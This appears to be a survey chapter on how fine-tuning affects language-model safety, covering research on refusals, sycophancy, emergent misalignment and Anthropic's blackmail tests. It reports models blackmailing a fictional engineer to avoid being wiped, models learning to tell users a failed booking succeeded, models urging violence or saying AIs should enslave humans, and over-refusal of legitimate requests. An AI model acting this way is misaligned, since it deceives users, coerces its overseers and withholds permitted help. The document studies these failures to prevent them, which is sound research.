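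Making a model refuse more malicious requests can also make it refuse more legitimate ones, but training it to tell them apart can reduce this trade-off. Anthropic reports that on cybersecurity tests in its coding product, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. For Opus 5, it reports high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests and some of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

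Filters around a model can block harmless requests even when the model itself would answer them. Anthropic found that Fable 5 itself rarely over-refused on topics covered by its usage policy. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when one evaluator, Artificial Analysis, tested Fable 5, about 8% of the tasks went to an older model, and that Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic says that its classifiers for Fable 5.1 produce fewer false alarms but will still block some harmless uses, because the company has chosen a wide safety margin.

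### Remedies and their limits

OpenAI's published rules already discouraged sycophancy when it released the update, but written principles change a model only if the developer builds them into its training or tests.

One way to do this is AI feedback, in which a second model replaces human raters and judges answers against written principles. Anthropic described an early version, Constitutional AI, in 2022. Shapira and colleagues see such methods as a way to avoid inheriting human raters' biases. But the wording of the principles can bring those biases back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rules for 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness. The rule it wrote for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

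The researchers trained a small Llama model on each set of rules and on a matching set that favoured the opposite value. Inappropriate agreement was 0.34 percentage points higher with the original rules than with their opposites after 10 training steps, and 2.95 points higher after 1,000. The effect was modest even though the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Still, the effect grew steadily, which shows that training amplified a flaw a person could have spotted by reading the rules.

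A developer can also reward or penalise specific conduct. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty on agreeing replies that stops training from making them more common. In the notation above, this penalty is $\beta \log(m_1/m_0)$, or about 1.58 in the invented example with $\beta = 0.5$. Subtracting it from the agreeing reply's reward keeps agreement at 1%, raises corrections to 95%, and lifts the average true value from 0.58 to 0.94. In practice, the developer needs software that detects both a false belief and an answer that endorses it. This software is another proxy, and hard optimisation can exploit its mistakes too.

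OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour or personality problems block a release, even when user trials look good. These changes would probably have stopped the April update. But a test catches only what its designers thought to measure, and OpenAI expects its tests to miss some problems.

### Training on an operator's own ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the pharmacy's cheap option by training Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the tool the model used to book tickets failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, it learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when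 users wanted approval for them.

The model could also learn to do this selectively. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, it learned to recognise them from their background details and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Adding safety examples to the training reduced the harm only a little, while improving the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Real customers will differ from simulated ones, and the researchers acknowledge that one of their settings was unrealistic. But the behaviour appeared even when only a small minority of users rewarded bad answers, and a pharmacy's customers could easily include such a minority.

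Suppose customers rate 10,000 conversations, and in 100 of them the customer wants permission to exceed a dose. If the assistant went from refusing all 100 to approving them all, and those customers changed their thumbs-down to thumbs-up, its approval rating would rise by one percentage point, which the chain would see as a slight improvement in the product.

Customer ratings are therefore a risky target for safety training, but still useful for finding problems. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The chain could have a pharmacist review every conversation that got a thumbs-down and every conversation about exceeding a dose, whatever its rating, and train only on the pharmacist's verdicts.

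## Fine-tuning that weakens safety training: harmless data and insecure code

Even if the pharmacy chain trains its model only on harmless replies that pharmacists have approved, the model may become more willing to help with dangerous requests. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that the developer's safety training adjusted, and ordinary examples can undo a surprising amount of that training.

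A file with a narrow fault can do a different kind of damage. Models trained to write insecure code have gone on to give malicious answers to questions that have nothing to do with code, while usually still refusing openly harmful requests. The two problems show up in different tests and need different remedies. (People can also strip a model's safeguards on purpose by fine-tuning it, which is one reason developers restrict and monitor access to training.)

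### The first measurements

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. They trained for one epoch, using the officially recommended settings for Llama. Before and after training, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions covering 11 categories that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. GPT-4 scored the answers for harm from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that scored 5.

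| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo: before | After | Llama 2 7B: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

In every case the researchers present, fine-tuning weakened refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more than other refusals. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally made the model less safe. Extra epochs did not always do so, perhaps because an overtrained model answers all requests less well, including harmful ones.

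Qi and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The model may forget its safety training, as networks often forget old tasks while learning new ones. Helpfulness and harmlessness can also conflict, and fine-tuning on helpful answers trains only helpfulness.

### A hundred examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found much greater damage from much less data. They used three versions each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B: the released model, and that model after further SFT on either 256 or about 10,000 safety examples. They then fine-tuned each version for five epochs on either 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples, sometimes changing all the weights and sometimes using LoRA. The table gives the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer, as judged by GPT-4o mini.

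| Model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 9.1% |
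| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 69.4% | 21.2% |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 57.6% | 16.7% |

The models with extra safety training produced no unsafe answers when tested before fine-tuning, but the extra training did little to protect them from its effects. When fine-tuning changed all the weights, the versions trained on 256 safety examples ended up less safe than the released models. An operator can therefore infer little from a clean test result about how well a model's refusals will survive further training.

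General ability fell by less. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the Llama model with 256 safety examples dropped from 66% to 52% after training on 100 examples, and the matching Qwen model dropped from 74% to 71%. Guessing scores 25%, so the Llama model still lost about a third of its lead over guessing. Training all the weights for five epochs was fairly aggressive, and some of the lost safety may be part of more general damage to the model.

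The LoRA results are better evidence that refusals are unusually fragile. After LoRA training on 5,000 examples, the same Llama model lost only two points on MMLU, while its unsafe answers rose from zero to 58.8%. The LoRA results are also more useful to a pharmacy with a few hundred examples. LoRA did little harm at 100 examples in most of the models, but an operator can't assume that larger training sets will be as safe.

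### Recognising harm without refusing

Guo and colleagues argue that the damaged model still detects a harmful request but no longer turns that detection into a refusal. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers and passes it to the next. On their account, earlier layers detect that a request is harmful, the last few layers use that signal to produce a refusal, and training on harmless data mainly disrupts the second step.

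The researchers looked for the signal by applying the model's final step, which converts internal numbers into a score for each token, to every layer's output. In the fine-tuned model, scores for words that begin a refusal still rose through the later layers, but scores for words that begin a compliant answer rose earlier and finished higher.

They then used a technique called activation patching. They gave the same harmful request to the safe model and to its fine-tuned copy, copied the safe model's internal numbers at one layer into the fine-tuned model, and let it carry on from there. Let $m$ be the margin by which the best-scoring refusal word beats the best-scoring compliant word at the start of the answer. The share of the refusal that the copying restores is

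$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{tuned}}}{m_{\text{safe}} - m_{\text{tuned}}}$$

Copying the last layer's output restored 96.9%. Copying it the other way, from the fine-tuned model into the safe one, made compliant words win.

The 96.9% is weak evidence of where the damage lay. Almost nothing happens after the last layer except the conversion into scores, so copying that layer's output would restore most of the refusal wherever in the network the damage was. The smaller recovery from copying an earlier layer is more informative, because the fine-tuned model's later layers then received an undamaged signal and still did not make full use of it.

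A further measurement concerns how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. For a block of weights, the researchers computed

$$s = \max_{\|v\|=1}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (v\cdot g_i)^2$$

Here $g_i$ lists how quickly the log-probability of refusing the $i$-th of $N$ harmful requests changes as each weight changes, and $v$ is any direction of weight change with length 1. A large $s$ means a small step in the worst direction can greatly change the probability of refusing. After training on 100 harmless examples, $s$ rose 11.2-fold in one part of the last layer, while the corresponding figure for science questions rose only 1.2-fold.

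The rise in $s$ fits the account, but it could result from rarer refusals rather than cause them. The slope of the log-probability of refusing is close to zero when the model is almost certain to refuse, and it grows as refusing becomes less likely. Any training that made refusals rarer would therefore tend to raise $s$, whatever the mechanism.

The strongest support for this is how few examples it takes to restore refusals. Ten safety examples were enough to bring unsafe answers back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Ten examples can hardly teach a model which kinds of request are harmful, so it presumably still had that knowledge. Scores on general tests mostly held steady during the added safety training, but those tests might not show whether the model had also begun to refuse harmless questions.

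Forcing each answer to begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also partly restored refusals, without any training. Unsafe answers fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with 10,000. This is weaker evidence, because a model forced to open with an apology might go on to refuse almost anything.

### Whether particular examples are to blame

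An older explanation is gradient conflict. Each training example pushes the model's weights in some direction, called its gradient, and a few harmless examples happen to push them in directions that weaken refusals. If this fully explained the loss of safety training, an operator could prevent it by finding and deleting those examples.

Guo and colleagues tested this with two published methods for ranking examples by conflict. After training on the 100 least conflicting Alpaca examples, the released Llama model gave unsafe answers to 52.7% of harmful requests under one method and 66.7% under the other, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples. For the version with 10,000 safety examples, the examples chosen by the second method did slightly more damage than random ones. Conflict therefore seems to affect how bad the damage is without being necessary for it. However, even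 the least conflicting Alpaca examples may still conflict a little, so the experiment doesn't rule out the older view.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep part of the older account in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*. They recorded how a model's weights move when it trains on harmful answers (the danger direction) and when it trains on safe preferences (the safety direction). Then they fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and tracked its movement in each direction. The weights drifted steadily in the danger direction and hardly moved in the safety direction. The drift was fast at first, but the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Later the drift slowed, yet the score fell below 1, as if the model had left a region where small weight changes had little effect on its safety.

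The researchers used SFT to find the danger direction and DPO to find the safety direction, so some of the overlap may reflect the training method more than the danger. But a gradual drift with a late collapse would explain why random examples do so much harm and why LoRA, which restricts how the weights can move, only delays the problem. Wang and colleagues also score each example by how far it pushes the weights in the danger direction. An operator could use these scores to screen a file that looks harmless to ordinary filters.

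### Stock refusals and reasoned ones

The wording of the original refusals may be part of the reason fine-tuning weakens safety training. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, collected two models' answers to 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions. Among answers to harmless instructions, the most common five-word opening accounted for about 1%. Among answers to harmful ones, the most common accounted for over 20%, and half of Llama 3 8B's answers began with "I cannot provide information".

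The researchers suspected that a model learns such a stock phrase as a habit with little connection to what the user asked. They trained a model to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, a fixed but unrelated sentence, or a reply specific to the request. It learned the refusal and the unrelated sentence equally fast, reproducing both almost perfectly within about 100 training steps. At the start of training, both also required much larger changes to the weights than the specific replies did.

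They then compared stock refusals with replies that explain why a request is harmful and redirect the user. They trained each of three base models on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones answered with one of the two kinds of refusal, then on 10,000 more harmless examples. The table gives the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer, using a lower threshold for harm than Qi and colleagues did.

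| Base model | Stock refusals: after safety training | After further tuning | Reasoned refusals: after safety training | After further tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.3% | 74.8% | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9% | 86.5% | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.9% | 79.8% | 35.1% | 60.6% |

Training on reasoned refusals made every model safer than training on stock ones, both before and after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues present this as better retention of safety training, but the table only partly supports this. Only Llama clearly lost less safety with reasoned refusals. Qwen's harmful answers rose by 30 points with reasoned refusals and by 26 with stock ones, so it ended safer only because it started safer. Even with reasoned refusals, all three models answered most harmful requests harmfully after fine-tuning, a rate too high for any operator to accept.

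The reasoned replies were also longer and more varied than the stock ones, and the researchers say they have not separated the effects of these differences. They found that the safer models weren't just refusing everything, since they refused harmless but sensitive questions about as often as models trained on stock refusals. Anthropic's experiments on blackmail suggest that teaching reasons has had larger effects on other kinds of conduct.

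In these experiments, SFT on harmless data undid preference training as readily as it undid refusals taught by demonstration. After DPO on an ordinary set of safety preferences, a Mistral model gave harmful answers to only 0.06% of harmful requests, but fine-tuning on harmless examples raised that to 75.4%. When DPO instead used preference pairs chosen for natural, helpful wording, the rate after fine-tuning was 71.3%.

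### Insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found the second problem by accident. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The users in the examples hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks.

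The model also changed in ways unrelated to code. When asked for its philosophical thoughts about AI, it replied that AIs should enslave humans. It advised a user who was tired of their husband to have him killed. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. They measured it with eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. They had GPT-4o judge the answers and excluded incoherent ones. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original model never did. GPT-4.1 reached about 50% after the same training, while weaker models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo gave misaligned answers much less often.

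Three comparisons help to explain the result:

- Models trained on secure code for the same kind of task did not become misaligned, so coding examples as such were not to blame.
- Models trained to stop refusing harmful requests complied with such requests, but did not show the same malice towards ordinary users.
- Models trained on the same insecure code, in conversations where the user had asked for it for a purpose such as teaching, did not become misaligned on these tests either.

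The third comparison is the most interesting because the code was identical and only the user's request differed. Betley and colleagues conclude that the result depends on the intent the examples imply. Slipping flaws into code that a user trusts is a betrayal, but supplying the same flaws for a lesson is helpful.

However, intent can't be the whole explanation. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced emergent misalignment by training on harmless conversations in which the assistant expresses unpopular tastes. For example, a user might ask what music the assistant likes, and it answers that it enjoys out-of-tune recorder solos.

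Most operators will never train on insecure code, but some could train on careless advice. Betley and colleagues describe other teams' experiments in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips on extreme sports produced misalignment rates of up to 40%. A pharmacy that built its training file from old customer emails without having a pharmacist check them might include quite a few wrong answers. Most or all of the answers in the experiments' files were bad. An honest archive would have a smaller share of bad answers, but a smaller share can still have an effect.

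### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why a model trained on insecure code doesn't just learn to write insecure code and otherwise stay the same. They found that a model can learn the narrow behaviour alone, but only if training includes an extra penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of drift also used in RLHF.

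The broad solution reached a lower training loss than the narrow one and was more stable when perturbed. It also had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining-like text, which suggests that the model already had something like a general concept of bad conduct. A narrow solution requires the model to learn both the bad behaviour and the boundary of where it applies. Ordinary SFT has no examples from outside that boundary, so the loss does not reward the model for learning it.

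As with the pharmacy's painkiller examples, the training file fits more than one rule, and here the alarming rule is easier to learn. Soligo and colleagues note that experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment.

Soligo and colleagues also report that models misaligned by different datasets share one internal direction for misalignment, which developers might monitor or remove. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that this holds only for some datasets. On an Olmo model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar (0.77, where 1 is identical), but the directions from bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised them to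 15.3%.

Similarity to the training data predicted misalignment. Li and colleagues took 822 real user prompts and measured how close each was to the training examples inside the model before fine-tuning. The closer the prompt, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only prompted to act evil showed no such consistent pattern, which counts against the popular idea that fine-tuning switches the model to an evil character. Changing only the format, by rewriting bad advice as code or insecure code as advice, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

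### How common it is

The rates in the original experiments are a poor guide to other models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein that found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, mainly at the largest sizes. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is sensitive to superficial features of the data. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. This rapid correction disappeared when the lengths were matched.

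Part of the disagreement is about measurement. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that most studies use a handful of questions and a single score, which can confuse malice with a general loss of ability. They built a test of 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous content, and excluded items on the same subject as the training data. They applied it to eight open-weight models and 13 datasets. Models with nearly the same overall score often had quite different faults, so an operator that looked only at that score could easily miss the fault that mattered most to its customers.

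For 12 of the datasets, they also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models showed almost no emergent misalignment. An operator whose training answers are good therefore has little reason to fear emergent misalignment, although its model may still refuse fewer harmful requests. Domingues and colleagues also list several studies in which reinforcement learning, rather than SFT, produced emergent misalignment, including cases where models learned to cheat on their tasks.

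### Telling the two problems apart

| | After training on harmless data | After training on narrowly bad data |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful requests | The model complies more often | The model usually still refuses |
| Ordinary questions | Answers are normal | Some answers are malicious, dangerous or deceptive |
| Test that reveals it | A set of harmful requests | Open questions on many subjects, some in the format of the training data |
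| First remedy | A few safety examples at the end of training | Removing or correcting the bad answers |

Developers usually check a fine-tuned model's safety by giving it a set of harmful requests. This would catch a model that has stopped refusing, but a model trained on insecure code might pass. If the pharmacy's assistant had lost its refusals, it would tell a customer how to exceed the maximum dose if asked. With the kind of problem that insecure code causes, it might refuse that customer but give reckless advice to someone with a headache.

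### Inoculation prompting

When a training file contains a bad trait that the operator can't easily remove, one remedy is to tell the model to show that trait during training. Tan and colleagues call this inoculation prompting. They give the training examples a system prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave the prompt out when the model is in use.

The simplest demonstration used answers to mathematics questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary SFT taught the model both habits. When "You always speak in Spanish" was added to every training example, the model learned to write in capitals but kept answering in English. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code examples greatly reduced emergent misalignment, and the same prompt also worked for two other datasets. The models still learned the narrow tasks they were trained on, including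 writing insecure code.

The SFT loss may explain why this works. The push on an example answer is roughly one minus the probability the model already gives it. If bad code has a probability of 0.01, the push is 0.99, and training has to change the model a good deal. If the system prompt raises that probability to 0.9, the push is only 0.1. Tan and colleagues propose a similar mechanism, in which the prompt makes the behaviour less surprising and so reduces the pressure for a general change. Consistent with this, a prompt that described the flaw in the code worked, while a very similar prompt that didn't mention the flaw failed. The mechanism would also explain the benign-purpose version of the insecure-code experiment, in which the user's request makes the flaws unsurprising.

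A second paper with the same short title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), describes a similar test in which training rewarded answers that were both playful and brief. With a prompt asking for brevity, the model kept almost all the playfulness but almost none of the brevity. However, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* notes that in other settings the method made two of six models more willing to carry out explicit requests for the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

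### Remedies that hide the problem

A model can pass the standard tests and still be misaligned in some circumstances. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested several remedies by adding cues from the training data to the test questions.

One remedy is to dilute the insecure code with harmless data. Betley and colleagues describe earlier work in which misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the training file was insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, and GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions even when the mixture was 90% insecure code. But when a system prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string, as in a coding task, the rate rose to 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code.

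The cue doesn't have to be technical. In another experiment, a fifth of the training file was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was normal recipes without fish. GPT-4o trained on this file answered the standard questions well, but when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. A pharmacy file with sound advice on everything except one family of medicines might produce a similar fault that only customers asking about those medicines would see.

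Even after further training on 10,000 good conversations, models first trained on insecure code could pass the standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt resembled a coding task. GPT-4.1 trained on the benign-purpose version of the insecure-code data was also misaligned when a question included cues from the training prompts, such as a statement that the task was educational.

Models trained with an inoculation prompt sometimes misbehaved when they later received a similar system prompt, even a harmless one or one with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker when the training answers came from the model itself or included written reasoning, but did not disappear. All these remedies still lowered the overall rate of bad behaviour, so they are worth using. However, an operator may wrongly take a clean result on standard questions as proof that the fault has gone.

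### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

The obvious defence against losing refusals when fine-tuning on harmless data is to mix safety examples into the training file. Qi and colleagues tried this when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset. Adding 250 examples of refusals cut the share of answers rated most harmful from 31.8% to 21.8%. Adding 1,000 did no better, at 22.1%, and both rates were still well above the original model's 5.5%.

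This result is much weaker than the complete recovery Guo and colleagues achieved with ten examples. The models and settings differ, but the order of training may be the main reason. Guo and colleagues gave the safety examples last, so no later harmless examples could undo their effect. The repair is probably no more durable than the original safety training, since models that gave no unsafe answers lost their refusals after another 100 harmless examples. An operator would therefore have to repeat the repair after every round of training.

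Other methods try to limit the damage during fine-tuning. LoRA is the simplest and, at small scale, the most effective of those Guo and colleagues tested. They also tried an optimiser called ASAM, which looks for weights where small changes do little harm. With 100 examples, it cut the released Qwen model's unsafe answers from 63.6% to 32.7%, but with 5,000 it gave that model no protection. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) locate the directions in a model's internal numbers that go with refusing, then penalise any training that moves the numbers along them. They report that models kept refusals close to the original level and still learned their tasks competitively. But their analysis of the damage used harmful training examples, so their explanation of it may not apply to harmless ones.

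RefusalGuard requires access to the model's internals. A customer of a hosted service may control little more than the training file and the number of epochs, so they would have to rely on safety examples and testing.

For the pharmacy, a cautious run would use LoRA on a few hundred checked replies and finish with a small set of specially written refusals, each explaining to the customer why the dose matters. The chain should then compare the old and new models on harmful requests, with the leaflets in the prompt because retrieved documents also weaken refusals. It should also compare them on ordinary questions. Many of these should be plain questions about medicines in the four-part form, with a pharmacist reading the answers, because misalignment is worst close to the training data.

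## Teaching reasons as well as actions: Anthropic's blackmail experiments

In 2025 Anthropic reported a test in which language models from many developers sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid a shutdown. The models were real products with safety training. Anthropic then tried to train the behaviour out of Claude, its own family of models. It first used SFT on about 10,000 examples of a model resisting a similar temptation, which barely helped. A much smaller set of SFT data, less like the test, almost eliminated the behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports both results, which together come closest to testing whether good examples are enough.

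### The fictional dilemmas

In the blackmail test, the model handles email for an organisation. Its system prompt gives it a goal, which in one version is to serve American interests. The model learns from the emails that an employee, Kyle, is about to wipe it with senior management's approval, and that he is having an affair. Nobody asks the model to do anything wrong. It can accept the decision, object openly, or threaten to expose the affair unless Kyle calls off the wipe.

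Models that chose blackmail often wrote out a justification. One called the threat "an ethical gray area" and went ahead, reasoning that it could not serve American interests if it were shut down. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96% of the time.

Two similar tests give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Anthropic calls all three tests honeypots because each tempts the model to misbehave and checks whether it does.

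The blackmail scenario is deliberately melodramatic. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), said the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". The 96% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often an office assistant would blackmail anyone. The tests are more useful as a measure of generalisation, because developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, and a honeypot shows how the model behaves in a situation its safety training didn't cover.

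### Why safety training did not prevent it

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the behaviour. Safety training might have rewarded it by accident. Other training, such as practice at coding, might have produced it as a side effect. Or safety training might not have covered such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They think a gap in the safety data is mostly to blame. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of that data was chats, with no examples of a model using tools to act on its own. Chats give a model plenty of practice at refusing bad requests. But a honeypot contains no bad request, so the model has to recognise for itself that one of its options is wrong.

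On this account, the model treats the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as such stories usually go. Pretraining data includes a lot of science fiction about AIs that behave badly. One experiment supporting this idea used a version of the sabotage test about cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved fairly often when the AI in the scenario was called Claude, and much more when it had another name. Safety training had apparently taught the model to behave well as a character called Claude more than in other roles.

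Anthropic also ran a small version of its safety training on a Haiku model, its smallest class. The rate of misconduct fell slightly and soon levelled off. If the training encouraged blackmail, the rate should have risen, so this result counts against the first explanation. It is weaker evidence against the second, because the run used mainly safety data and left out most of the other training that might have been responsible.

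### Ten thousand examples of good conduct

The researchers first tried training on near-copies of the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and Sonnet 4 responded to them. Another model discarded every transcript in which Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option, which left about 10,000 for SFT. The table shows the average rate of misconduct across the three honeypots after this and later attempts.

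| SFT data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, good conduct with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The fall from 22% to 15% is surprisingly small, since every example showed the right behaviour in almost the right setting. A calculation suggests why. To eliminate replies that have a total probability of $p$, a model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from its starting point must be at least $-\log(1-p)$. If Sonnet 4 took the bait in 22% of the training scenarios, as it did in the tests, this comes to

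$$-\log(1-0.22) \approx 0.25$$

That is a small change, and the training spreads it over transcripts of about 3,000 tokens each. The model would have written most of those tokens anyway, so it learns very little from them. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training a model on its own filtered answers does little harm to its existing skills, but such training may also do little to correct its faults.

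The researchers also tried choosing transcripts by their scores from Anthropic's RLHF reward model, which is trained on human preferences, but the results were worse. They suspect that the reward model, like Claude, had not learned well how an AI should behave in such a situation. An operator that switched from demonstrations to preference training would have run into the same problem.

### Adding the reasoning

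Next, the researchers changed how Sonnet 4 wrote the examples. They added an instruction to its system prompt while it responded, then deleted the instruction before training. They tried several instructions, aimed at qualities such as honesty, transparency or deference to human decisions. The most effective one combined several of these, telling the model to admit uncertainty, oppose deception, and argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to people. Training on the answers written with that instruction cut misconduct to about 3%.

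Two of the published transcripts show the difference, although both pass a filter that checks only whether the AI misbehaved. In one, written without an added instruction, an AI that inspects damaged boats could sabotage a rival system before a comparison test. It writes at length about the rival's dangerous record and the AI's own goals, and rules out sabotage in a single sentence. In the other, written with the combined instruction, an AI could alter performance data before a similar comparison. It explains that this would be falsification, objects that the comparison is unfair, and decides to raise the matter through proper channels.

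The reasoning in these examples is part of the visible answer because the researchers had turned off the model's private reasoning. This probably affects what the model learns from them in SFT, since the loss covers every token. Only a few tokens in the boat transcript concern the ethical choice, while a much larger share of the other transcript gives reasons that also apply to other temptations.

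An instruction can also stay in the prompt during training. Examples of very good conduct reduced later misconduct further when they followed an instruction describing an AI that stops at nothing to achieve its goals. This is the reverse of inoculation prompting, because the ruthless instruction makes good conduct less probable and SFT has to change the model more to produce it.

### Advice about someone else's dilemma

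A model trained on near-copies of a test may learn only to pass the test. So the researchers built a dataset called "difficult advice", in which the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice in a chat.

In one example, a security architect at a power grid complains that attackers move faster than the staff who must approve defensive measures. Approval has been required since an accident in which an automated response cut off power to 47,000 customers. The architect asks Claude for a number specifying how much more the software should do without approval. Claude declines to give one because the decision belongs to people who know the grid and are accountable for it. Claude asks what caused the accident, suggests automating only the measures that are easy to reverse, and looks for ways to speed up approval.

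Three million tokens of such conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies. The model trained on the conversations also did best overall on a separate automated audit for many kinds of misconduct, whereas training on near-copies did not improve the audit results.

Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic honeypots, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from the ones it was trained on, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. But it trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on close imitations of the test, so their scores are much weaker evidence of good character than those of later models.

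The advice data is related to the test. The researchers gave Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, which was a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked which principles in its constitution were relevant. The conversations then drew on those principles. They differ from the honeypots in form, but many of them probably raise related questions about rules and human oversight, as the power grid example does. The result is still useful, because a developer can often name the principle at stake without foreseeing every situation where it will apply.

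### What the rewriting step changed

To write each advice example, Claude drafted a user's question, revised it, and answered it while a relevant part of the constitution was in the system prompt. A new instance of Claude then compared the answer with that part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it more closely.

The researchers left out individual steps to see which ones mattered. Without the revision of the question, misconduct was 2%, which was within the margin of error of the result with every step included. Without the final rewrite, in which Claude corrected its own answers, misconduct was 19%, nearly as high as with no training. So the advice format did very little by itself, even though Claude had the constitution available when it first wrote the answers.

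Kutasov and colleagues plausibly conclude that reasons matter more than actions, but their experiments don't isolate the effect of reasons. Rewriting an answer can change its length, tone and caution as well as its ethical argument, and no version removed only the explanation while keeping the advice the same. The honeypot comparison comes closer because both sets of examples showed good conduct, but the added instructions also called for deference and respect for rules. The safer conclusion is that two sets of acceptable answers can have very different effects, and that a filter for bad conduct can't distinguish between them.

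### Documents and stories

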